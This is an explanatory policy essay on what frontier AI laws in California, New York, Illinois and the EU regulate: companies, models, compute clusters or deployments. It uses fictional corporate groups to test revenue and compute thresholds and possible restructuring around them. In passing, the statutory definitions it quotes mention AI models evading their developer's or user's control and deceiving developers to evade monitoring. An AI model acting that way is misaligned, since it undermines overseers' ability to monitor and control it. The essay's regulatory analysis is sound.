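# Choosing what frontier AI law regulates: the company, the model, the computing cluster or the deployment

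## What is a regulated unit, and what are the four candidates?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have all enacted laws on such models to address the gravest risks, such as help with making biological weapons or an AI system escaping human control. Every such law depends on defining what it regulates, because a duty to publish a safety report has little effect unless people can tell who must publish it and what it must be about.

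A law's regulated unit is the thing it defines in order to decide whether its obligations apply. The four main candidates are the company that develops AI, the trained model, the compute cluster (a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run), and deployment, the act of making a model available to others. The choice matters a great deal when different companies train the model, own the chips and sell the model, as is often the case in 2026. When a single company does all three, the choice hardly matters because any of the four would put the obligations on that company.

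### How a frontier AI service is produced

Production starts with training. A developer gathers a very large body of text, code and images and runs a program that adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of its data. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour by showing it chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). The result is a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, even if they had no part in making it.

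The file of model weights can belong to a company other than the one that trained the model. Many business groups keep patents and trademarks in a separate company that licenses them to the others, and they can do the same with weights. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's frontier AI law, requires a large developer to renew its filing with the state whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

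Companies already routinely use chips that other companies own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents most of its computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main suppliers, joined by SpaceX through a series of deals between May and October 2026. Even under Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for its own data centres, outside partners handle the property, power and daily management, and lease the computing power to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company's share prospectus shows that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies carry the capacity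 on their balance sheets, and Anthropic's promise to pay lets them finance it.

SpaceX trains its own Grok models on clusters called Colossus and Colossus II and rents capacity on both to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced in Willison (2026). SpaceX will also rent up to $51.3 billion of AI chips and related equipment under a lease of 1 December 2026, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). An entity managed by an affiliate of Apollo, an investment firm, will buy the equipment and lease it to SpaceX. An official who asked whose cluster trained a given model might therefore find that one company owns the chips, another runs the building, and two rival developers use the cluster.

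After training, a hosting company loads the model's weights onto servers and answers users' requests, work that engineers call inference. Buyers get access either through a consumer product, such as a chat application, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The seller also need not be the developer. Amazon's cloud arm, for example, sells Claude to its business customers through a service called Bedrock. So the company that trains the model, the owner of its weights, the owner of the chips, the operator of the servers and the seller of access can be five different companies.

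Each candidate unit corresponds to a different point in this chain. Company-based proposals usually apply to developers above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and illustrate it with a law that would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Model-based laws apply to the model itself, most often based on the amount of computation used to develop it.

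The case for regulating the cluster is that a government could reach its operators fairly easily. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of workshops in 2023, observed that a small number of companies ran the large data centres where frontier training took place. A government could, for example, require these companies to check who their very large customers are. But Toner and Fist also warned that onerous rules could drive developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are much harder to regulate.

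Deployment, the last candidate, has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. A developer has not deployed a model if it only uses the model internally, or if it gives the model to an outside tester mainly for development or evaluation.

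The choice of unit determines which companies the law covers. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on models that others developed. These companies make up most of the AI supply chain.

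### Training compute, affiliates and control

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. The totals are usually written as powers of ten because they are so large; 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Engineers can calculate the figure in two ways. For the usual kind of language model, it is approximately six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^26 operations. Engineers can also multiply the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds.

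Lawmakers like this measure for reasons that Toner and Fist set out. Within a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability. Training compute is also fairly simple to define and verify. And because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars even in 2023, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

Counting training compute has become harder since then. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute, whereas by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. Both state laws therefore count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. They leave unclear whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in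 a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point.

Affiliate and control are terms from company law. A large business usually consists of a parent company and its subsidiaries. Each is a separate legal person with its own assets and debts, and a duty that binds one does not automatically bind the others. The affiliate test is one way for a law to take related companies into account. Under California's frontier law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person controls both, directly or through intermediaries. New York's law uses the same wording.

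The answer then depends on control, which neither statute defines. US securities regulations define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. A majority of the voting shares will nearly always be enough. It is less clear whether a half share, a minority stake with a veto, or a supply contract that the other company needs to survive would be enough. New York's statute, unlike California's, defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that coordinate closely might count as one person even without a common owner. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and no court has yet decided how broadly that phrase applies.

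### Four jobs that a unit can do

Arguments over company-based and model-based regulation often go wrong because a law can use a unit in several ways. The unit can supply the trigger, the measurable fact that brings something within the law, such as revenue, spending or training compute. It can identify the duty-holder, who must carry out the obligation and whom the state can penalise for failing to. It can be the object assessed, which the duty-holder must test, examine or report on. Where fines grow with size, a unit must also provide the base for calculating them, such as the turnover of one company or of its whole group.

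A legislature need not pick the same unit for all of these, and New York's did not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases its basic trigger on the model. Anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A heavier set of duties depends on the corporate group, and applies only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only the developer has these duties. An affiliate's revenue counts towards the total, but the affiliate has no duties unless it is also a frontier developer.

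The object assessed varies from one duty to the next. A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it deploys. The safety framework that a large developer has to write covers much more of the company's conduct, including its internal governance, its protection of unreleased weights and its handling of risks from models that it uses only internally. As for fines, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how severe the violation is. Turnover plays no part. (Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.)

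New York has also shown that a legislature can change one of these elements without changing the others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state replaced its original compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test. The state also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their former level but left the core transparency duties largely unchanged.

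Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same distinction between what triggers a law and what its duties cover. They would prefer a company-based trigger, but they accept that a statute could use a model-based one and still impose duties on everything risky the company does. Those duties could include some that have little to do with any one model, such as guarding algorithmic secrets or vetting new staff. "Entity-based" can thus describe either how a company comes within the law or which of its activities the duties cover, and the case for one is different from the case for the other.

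### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

A trigger is usually a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule, in which the regulator compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in the same month that he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, sorts the possible quantities into four kinds and finds a precedent for each in older regulation.

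Developer-level thresholds use properties of the business, such as revenue or number of employees. US workplace-safety rules, for example, exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. Cost-level thresholds measure what went into the model, such as training compute or the $100 million training cost in the bill that Newsom vetoed. Model-level thresholds measure what the finished model can do, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities. Consumer-safety law similarly limits the lead content of children's products, as measured by laboratory tests. Impact-level thresholds measure reach. The European Union's Digital Services Act already uses one, applying extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

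The authors think the best kind depends on the law's purpose and on practical matters such as timing. A developer can estimate its training compute before the run begins, but test results come only after development, and user numbers only after release. A rule about how to handle training data does little good if the developer learns that it is covered once the model is already on sale. The authors also consider how hard the quantity is to measure, whether experts agree on the method, and whether outsiders can check the answer. They point to earlier AI policy in New York that left companies to judge for themselves whether they were covered. As a result, many filed nothing.

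Bommasani and colleagues consider generic developer-level thresholds undesirable, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models while a huge company in another industry may do little AI work. That objection is strongest against headcount and weaker against AI-specific measures such as research spending. Revenue is also no longer a poor guide for the leading American developers. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should never be used alone and may work best as an easy first filter, since it doesn't measure how widely people use a model and efficiency gains quickly make any fixed number out of date. They find risk evaluations and measures of impact more promising in principle, but experts have yet to agree on which evaluations to trust, and a developer that publishes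 its model's weights may not know who uses them.

California's legislature later combined two of the measures the authors had reservations about, compute and revenue. But from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. According to AGORA's text of the statute, the department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

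These kinds of threshold do not match the four candidate units one for one. Training compute is a cost in Toner and Fist's scheme but a property of a model in the statutes. A count of users could describe one deployment or a whole company. Clusters are not on the list, although Toner and Fist note that whoever runs a computing facility may be able to check a developer's figures. Any fixed threshold also tempts people to stay under it. Their example is the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to break large payments into smaller ones.

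### The Alder group

We can compare the definitions by applying each one to Alder, a fictional group of companies. The parent, Alder Holdings, owns four companies outright and half of a fifth.

| Company | What it does | Owner | Sales to outsiders last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Research | Trains the models | Alder Holdings | None |
| Alder IP | Owns the weights | Alder Holdings | None |
| Alder Hosting | Runs the models and sells API access | Alder Holdings | $200 million |
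| Alder Apps | Sells the consumer product | Alder Holdings | $600 million |
| Alder Compute | Owns the chips | Half Alder Holdings, half an infrastructure fund | $100 million |

The sales figures exclude payments between the companies in the table. Alder Hosting is a hosting subsidiary, a group company that runs a model for users but did not train it. Alder Compute is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one asset, often with outside investors. A similar real arrangement is the Apollo-managed entity that will rent chips to SpaceX.

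Alder Research has trained two models. The flagship took 2×10^26 operations. The smaller model took 4×10^25 operations and was made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.

Alder Compute's cluster has 120,000 chips in two buildings. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the whole cluster can perform about 1.2×10^20. At that speed, training the flagship would take about 19 days. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed. At 40 percent, the flagship would take about 48 days and the smaller model fewer than ten.

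## What does a law that regulates the company cover?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company because some of the most serious risks of frontier AI do not come from any single model, and because legislators can keep track of a few large companies more easily than of a fast-changing technology.

### Risks that belong to no single model

Suppose a developer discovers a much better way of training models but guards the secret badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. Rules about how the developer tests or releases its models would do nothing to prevent this. They also wouldn't stop the developer from hiring, without proper vetting, an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or from quietly scrapping an internal check meant to catch such people.

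Other risks do involve models but also depend on what the company uses alongside them. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on its staff, trading strategies and other software. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's most capable model lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but the developer also owns a much weaker model that has it. A similar problem arises when several hundred small models work in parallel, each trained with too little compute to meet a model-based threshold.

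One argument for regulating the company is that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. US law regulates drugs largely product by product, which works because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so many financial rules apply to the bank as a whole. A deployed AI model is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it.

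Company-based duties would also make it less important to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A law could require a developer to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, the developer would have to disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

The second ground is stability, since legislators can follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold, whereas a test based on OpenAI's annual spending would have covered the company regardless. Companies change too, as SpaceX did when it moved from rockets into AI,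 but such changes make the news, and a legislature can follow them without understanding how reinforcement learning works.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law that would cover a company whose research spending reaches $1 billion, counting either what it spent in the previous calendar year or what it plans to spend in the current one. The money must go towards models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human ability across many kinds of task. A legislature could change the figure, count only spending on compute, or combine two tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for a regulator with little technical staff to watch closely.

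Their main worry about the proposal is that dangerous capabilities may spread. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss many developers of dangerous models. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks, so the law would remain necessary even if it was no longer enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. Another company-based law might work if only a few smaller firms had the dangerous models. If many did, governments could spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, or restrict who may possess or use such models, which would seriously infringe on personal liberty.

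In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### A company test inside a model test

California, New York and Illinois all use company size in their frontier AI laws, but none of them uses it alone. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies the same pair of tests as New York's law. The $500 million revenue test matters only for a company that is already a frontier developer, because it has trained or begun to train a foundation model above the 10^26 line. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.)

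New York adopted the same definitions in two steps. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, repeats the definitions almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

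Ball and Ramakrishnan thought hybrids of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step. Under these laws, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties if it has never trained a large model. Bommasani and colleagues' objection that company-size thresholds catch huge firms which do little AI work therefore mostly doesn't apply. But a software company that earns billions from AI products also has no duties if it has kept every model below 10^26 operations. The laws still depend on counting operations, which a pure company test would avoid.

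The two tests also take effect at different times. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 becomes a large one only on 1 January 2029. By then, its models may already have been in wide use for a year.

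None of the three laws defines gross revenue or limits it to AI, so SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches appears to count in the same way as its revenue from Grok subscriptions. California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, which seems to make the status permanent, but Illinois's definition uses the present tense, so a company that had stopped training such models might argue that it no longer counts. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law has neither limit, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

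### Which duties fall on which developers

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

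A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened. It can be harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

| Duty | Falls on | California | New York | Illinois |
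|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
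| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Add risk assessments and their results to the transparency report | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Large developers only | Yes | No | Yes |
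| Register and disclose owners | Large developers only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | Large developers only | No | No | From 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audits as the most significant difference between the three laws.

Smaller frontier developers have light transparency duties. Their report must give a website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it need not mention catastrophic risk.

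Smaller frontier developers also face almost no enforcement. Section 1427 of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's text, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or when it makes a prohibited false statement. It sets no penalty for other frontier developers. California and Illinois restrict their main penalties in the same way. So if a developer with $450 million in revenue lost control of a frontier model and someone died, it would have to report the incident, but these laws set no fine for failing to report it. Other laws might still provide remedies. In California, safety staff at any frontier developer can also sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

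For large developers, the duties cover some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-wide risks and miss others. They cover internal use well, because both the framework and the regular summaries must address it. They partly cover insider threats, because the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from its own staff and outsiders. But that requirement applies only to weights, so a company could comply in full without any plan for protecting its training methods, which a foreign government might want to steal.

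The framework also applies only to frontier models. In the example of the two interacting models, it would address the weaker one, which has the biological knowledge, only if the developer considered that model when assessing the stronger one. California's whistleblower rules are broader because they protect safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, however little compute it took to train.

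### Registration and owners in New York

New York and Illinois both bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. New York's regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. In September 2026, the office had only just begun to recruit permanent staff (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

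The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and contacts, and identifies its owners. The New York State Senate's text of section 1428 sets different rules for private and public companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent, or did so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is the person who actually benefits from owning the shares, even if they are registered in another name. If the developer or its parent has publicly traded shares, it must list only those who own 50 percent or more. A private company with a dozen big investors might therefore have to name them all, but might have nobody to name after selling shares to the public. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for such a sale, so it could soon move to the rule for public companies.

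The required list includes the developer's owners but not its subsidiaries or sister companies, even though their revenue counts in determining whether the developer is large. The office could add them, because it can require further information on the form.

A New York statement lasts two years and an Illinois one lasts a year. Developers must renew earlier if the information changes materially or they transfer the model. The regulator should therefore learn when a company sells its model's weights or transfers them to another company in its group. But the new owner does not become a frontier developer by acquiring the weights, because it did not train the model.

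A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. Over a year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the lowest revenue a large developer can have. The penalty clause also has a drafting flaw, because it covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" but the law never defines that term. A regulator might try to apply the clause to a company that hosts someone else's model, but only large frontier developers have a duty to file.

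Registration opened on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register. The office must publish a list of companies that have filed, but none had appeared by early December, so it is still unclear which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. A company that believes it falls below the revenue line does not have to file an explanation. Anyone who disagreed would probably have to turn to the attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

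### Revenue, research spending or compute spending

New York originally defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. This spending test never took effect because the revenue test replaced it.

The choice between revenue and spending matters most for a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell. Birch, another fictional company, has raised $3 billion from investors. Last year it had no revenue, spent $1.2 billion on AI research and trained one model with 1.5×10^26 operations. It uses the model only internally, to speed up its research.

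Birch is a frontier developer under all three laws but not a large one. An investor's revenue would count only if that investor controlled Birch. Birch therefore does not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It also does not have to publish the basic transparency report, because it has deployed nothing. It must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the laws impose no civil penalty on it for breaching either duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour company-wide duties partly because of the risk from powerful internal use, but the revenue test exempts Birch from nearly all of those duties.

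Both spending tests would cover Birch. Its spending of $1.2 billion exceeds the $1 billion in the sample trigger. Its training run would also have passed New York's original threshold. The compute would have cost about $208 million, assuming that a chip like Alder's costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed.

California's own statute gives some support for counting more than revenue. The Department of Technology reviews the definition of a large frontier developer each year, and it must aim for the definition to cover "well-resourced frontier developers". Birch is plainly well resourced. Revenue is a reasonable stand-in for resources once a company has a successful product, but a poor one before then.

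Revenue does have practical advantages, because companies already calculate it, auditors check it and tax authorities see it. Measuring research spending requires more judgement. SpaceX, for example, would have to separate its AI research from its rocket research and decide how to count an engineer who works on both. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition also depends on the aim of the research, so a company would have some room to describe its work as something narrower. But these disputes would mostly affect companies near the $1 billion threshold, since a company that spends $5 billion a year on general-purpose AI could hardly claim to spend less than $1 billion.

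Compute spending is easier to check when a developer rents its chips, because the supplier has the bills. If the developer owns its chips, the law would need a rule for pricing their use. Falling prices could also let a company train a frontier model without reaching a $100 million threshold. A run of 10^26 operations on Alder's chips costs about $139 million at $2 an hour, but about $69 million at $1 an hour. New York's original test would have reduced this problem by adding up a developer's spending on all its frontier models, whereas an annual test starts again from zero each January.

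An annual test based partly on planned spending can cover new companies quickly. Under the sample trigger, a new laboratory that budgeted $1 billion for its first year would have duties from the start. A test based on the previous year's revenue would not cover a new company that early unless the company had a rich affiliate.

### Alder under the state laws

Alder Research trained the flagship with 2×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer. It would not be a large one on its own, because it sells nothing to outsiders. But Alder Hosting and Alder Apps count as its affiliates because they have the same parent, and their sales of $200 million and $600 million bring the total to $800 million. Alder Compute would add $100 million if Alder Holdings controls it. Alder Holdings' half share doesn't settle whether it does, but Alder Research is a large frontier developer either way. That classification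 applies in California and, from January 2027, in New York and Illinois too, if Alder Research operates there.

All the duties then fall on Alder Research. It must write the safety framework, report incidents and register where the law requires it. Its disclosure statement would identify Alder Holdings as its owner, and anyone behind Alder Holdings with a large enough stake, but need not mention Alder Hosting, Alder Apps or Alder IP. Those three companies have no duties because they trained nothing, even though customers deal only with Alder Hosting and Alder Apps. The smaller model took only 4×10^25 operations to train, so it needs no transparency report and the framework does not have to cover it.

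The laws do not make clear whether Alder Research must produce a transparency report for the flagship. The report is due on deployment, which requires a third party, but the laws do not define "third party". Alder Research supplies the flagship to its sister companies, and they supply it to the public. A court would probably treat the public release as a deployment by Alder Research, since otherwise any developer with a separate sales company could avoid the report.

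The spending tests might produce different results. At $2 an hour, the flagship's training compute cost about $278 million, well above New York's original threshold. The two training runs together cost about $333 million. To meet the $1 billion trigger, Alder would have had to spend another $667 million or so on staff, data and experiments in the same year. Alder could therefore count as large by revenue but not by research spending, the reverse of Birch.

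Without Alder Apps' $600 million in revenue, the Alder group's revenue would be at most $300 million, and Alder Research would have only the lighter duties under the state laws.

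## How could a corporate group restructure itself out of a company-based law?

Alder could try to reach that lighter position, or escape the law completely, by changing which company does what. New York's law is a good test because it defines "person" broadly, and because an earlier version of the bill contained protections against restructuring that the current text lacks. No court has interpreted the law yet, so the results are predictions from its wording.

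### Two companies share a training run

Suppose that instead of training the flagship, Alder Research had trained a slightly smaller model with Cedar, an unrelated developer, and each company had used 0.9×10^26 operations. The total of 1.8×10^26 would make it a frontier model. But under the New York State Senate's definitions, a frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Neither company used that much, so on a literal reading neither would be a frontier developer, and nobody would have to report a disaster involving the model.

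The definition of a person probably defeats this reading, because it includes partnerships, joint ventures and groups acting in concert. Two developers that agree on a design, divide the work and end up with the same weights are very likely acting in concert. Together they passed the threshold, so the pair would be a frontier developer. Alder's lawyers could reply that the legislature expressly combined affiliates' revenue and chose not to combine their computing power. But affiliates need not cooperate on anything, so the legislature needed separate wording to include them all in the revenue test.

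Treating the pair as one developer would still cause practical problems. The pair may have no joint website to publish a report on and no joint bank account to pay a fine from. A court would probably hold each company responsible for the whole duty, though the law doesn't settle the point. The court would also have to decide whose revenue counts. If the Alder group and Cedar each had $300 million in revenue, the pair would be a large frontier developer only if the court added the two figures.

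Concerted action is much harder to show when companies train a model one after the other. Cedar might publish the weights of a model that took 0.9×10^26 operations, and Alder Research might train it for another 0.9×10^26 without coordinating with Cedar. New York includes the original run when it measures a modified model, so Alder's version is arguably a frontier model. But Alder performed only half the operations. The attorney general could argue that Alder "used" Cedar's operations by building on them, but that stretches the meaning of the word.

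### Research trains and Apps deploys

Alder Apps offers the flagship model to the public, but only Alder Research can be required to issue a transparency report for it. Alder Research might claim it doesn't have to, because it never makes the model available to a third party.

This claim fails because it requires Alder to treat Apps as part of Research during the handover and as an independent company during the sale. If a court considers Apps a third party, Research deploys the flagship when it hands the model over for commercial use, and the report is due by then, perhaps before the public launch. If the court decides Apps is not a third party because it belongs to the same group, then Apps's customers are third parties, and Research makes the model available to them through Apps.

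American company law generally favours treating Apps as separate. It has no statutory scheme for corporate groups, as Chatman (2021) points out in *Corporate Family Matters*. Groups usually benefit from this separate treatment, but here it would work against Alder.

An earlier version of the RAISE bill, the New York State Senate's 2025 print S. 6953-A, defined deployment more clearly. Its definition included making a model "foreseeably available" to third parties, and Research could hardly have denied that it foresaw what Apps would do. It also included a developer's own use of a model, apart from uses such as training and evaluation. The current law omits both parts of the definition.

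Alder has a better chance if Apps changes the flagship after receiving it. Only a frontier developer needs to produce a new transparency report for a substantially modified version. If Apps did the final fine-tuning, Research could say that its report accurately described the model it handed over, and that it never deployed the modified one. The attorney general would probably answer that Research and Apps acted in concert. That is a reasonable argument for two companies with the same parent, but it depends on how closely they worked together.

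### Alder sells the company that earns the revenue

Alder Holdings could instead sell Apps to a buyer it does not control. Suppose Apps keeps using the flagship and pays Alder a licence fee of $150 million a year. Apps' $600 million in sales no longer counts towards Alder's total, but the fee does, because it now comes from an outsider. The group's counted revenue falls from $900 million to $450 million, or from $800 million to $350 million without Alder Compute.

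| | With Alder Compute | Without Alder Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $900 million | $800 million |
| After the sale, with a $150 million fee | $450 million | $350 million |
| After the sale, with a $250 million fee | $550 million | $450 million |

Research would stop being a large frontier developer after a delay. If the sale closed on 31 December 2027, the revenue for 2027 would still include Apps, so Research would remain large throughout 2028 and lose the status on 1 January 2029. The law counts the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding year. Alder might argue for a faster exit by reading "affiliates" as its current affiliates, which would remove Apps' past sales from the total on the day of the sale. The better reading is that the law counts the companies that were affiliates in the preceding year, since otherwise a company could change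 its status with a sale on 31 December. But that reading also delays the heavier duties when a rich company buys a small developer.

The sale must also end Alder's control of Apps. If the licence let Alder choose Apps' managers, set its prices and approve its budget, Alder might still control Apps by contract, and the two would remain affiliates. An ordinary licence with safety conditions and a right to audit would probably not give Alder that much control.

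Alder Holdings could also spin off Apps by giving its shares in Apps to its own shareholders. If one founder held most of the votes in both companies, they would still be affiliates, because New York's definition of "person" includes individuals. If thousands of investors held the shares and none had control, the companies would probably stop being affiliates, even though the same people owned both.

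Alder Compute is a closer case because Alder Holdings owns exactly half. If Alder Holdings had a casting vote, or could appoint the chief executive without the infrastructure fund's agreement, it would probably control the company. If every major decision needed the fund's consent, Alder Holdings could block decisions but could not direct the company on its own. A court might then find that neither owner controlled the company, or that both did jointly. That finding would decide the case if the licence fee were $250 million, but would not matter if it were $150 million. The Department of Financial Services could settle the question in advance, since Davis Wright Tremaine describe its rulemaking authority as broad. Banking regulators already have detailed tests of control.

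A group is unlikely to sell its main product just to avoid these duties. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, while Alder would give up a business with $600 million in sales. A developer is more likely to sell a business for ordinary commercial reasons and fall below the threshold as a result. The same model would then serve the same customers through the same application, but its developer would no longer need a safety framework.

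### The weights go to a company that never trained a model

Suppose Alder sells the flagship's weights outright to Elm, a company that has never trained a model. Alder Research must renew its disclosure statement, but Elm can run the model, sell access to it or copy it without becoming a frontier developer.

Research keeps its status because it has trained a frontier model, but its duties don't fit the new situation well. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models". Alder could argue that the flagship stopped being its model when Elm bought it. The attorney general could answer that a developer's models are the ones it trained. Even if that is right, Research has to report only the incidents it learns about. It may never learn what happens on Elm's servers, and Elm, which would know, would have no duty to report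 it.

Alder could go further and close Research down after the sale. No company would then have duties for the flagship. A buyer of assets does not usually take on the seller's liabilities, although courts make exceptions when the buyer is really a continuation of the seller or the sale is fraudulent. If Elm had the same owners as Research and hired all its staff, a court might treat it as Research under a new name. A court would be much less likely to treat an independent buyer that way.

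The New York State Senate's 2025 print covered such a sale. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer. Elm would have inherited the duties even though it had trained nothing.

That clause had its own weakness, because it applied only if the seller kept no rights. If Research had kept even a minor right, such as permission to use the flagship in its own laboratory, Elm would not have become the large developer. The duties would not have lapsed, but they would have stayed with Research, which no longer ran the model.

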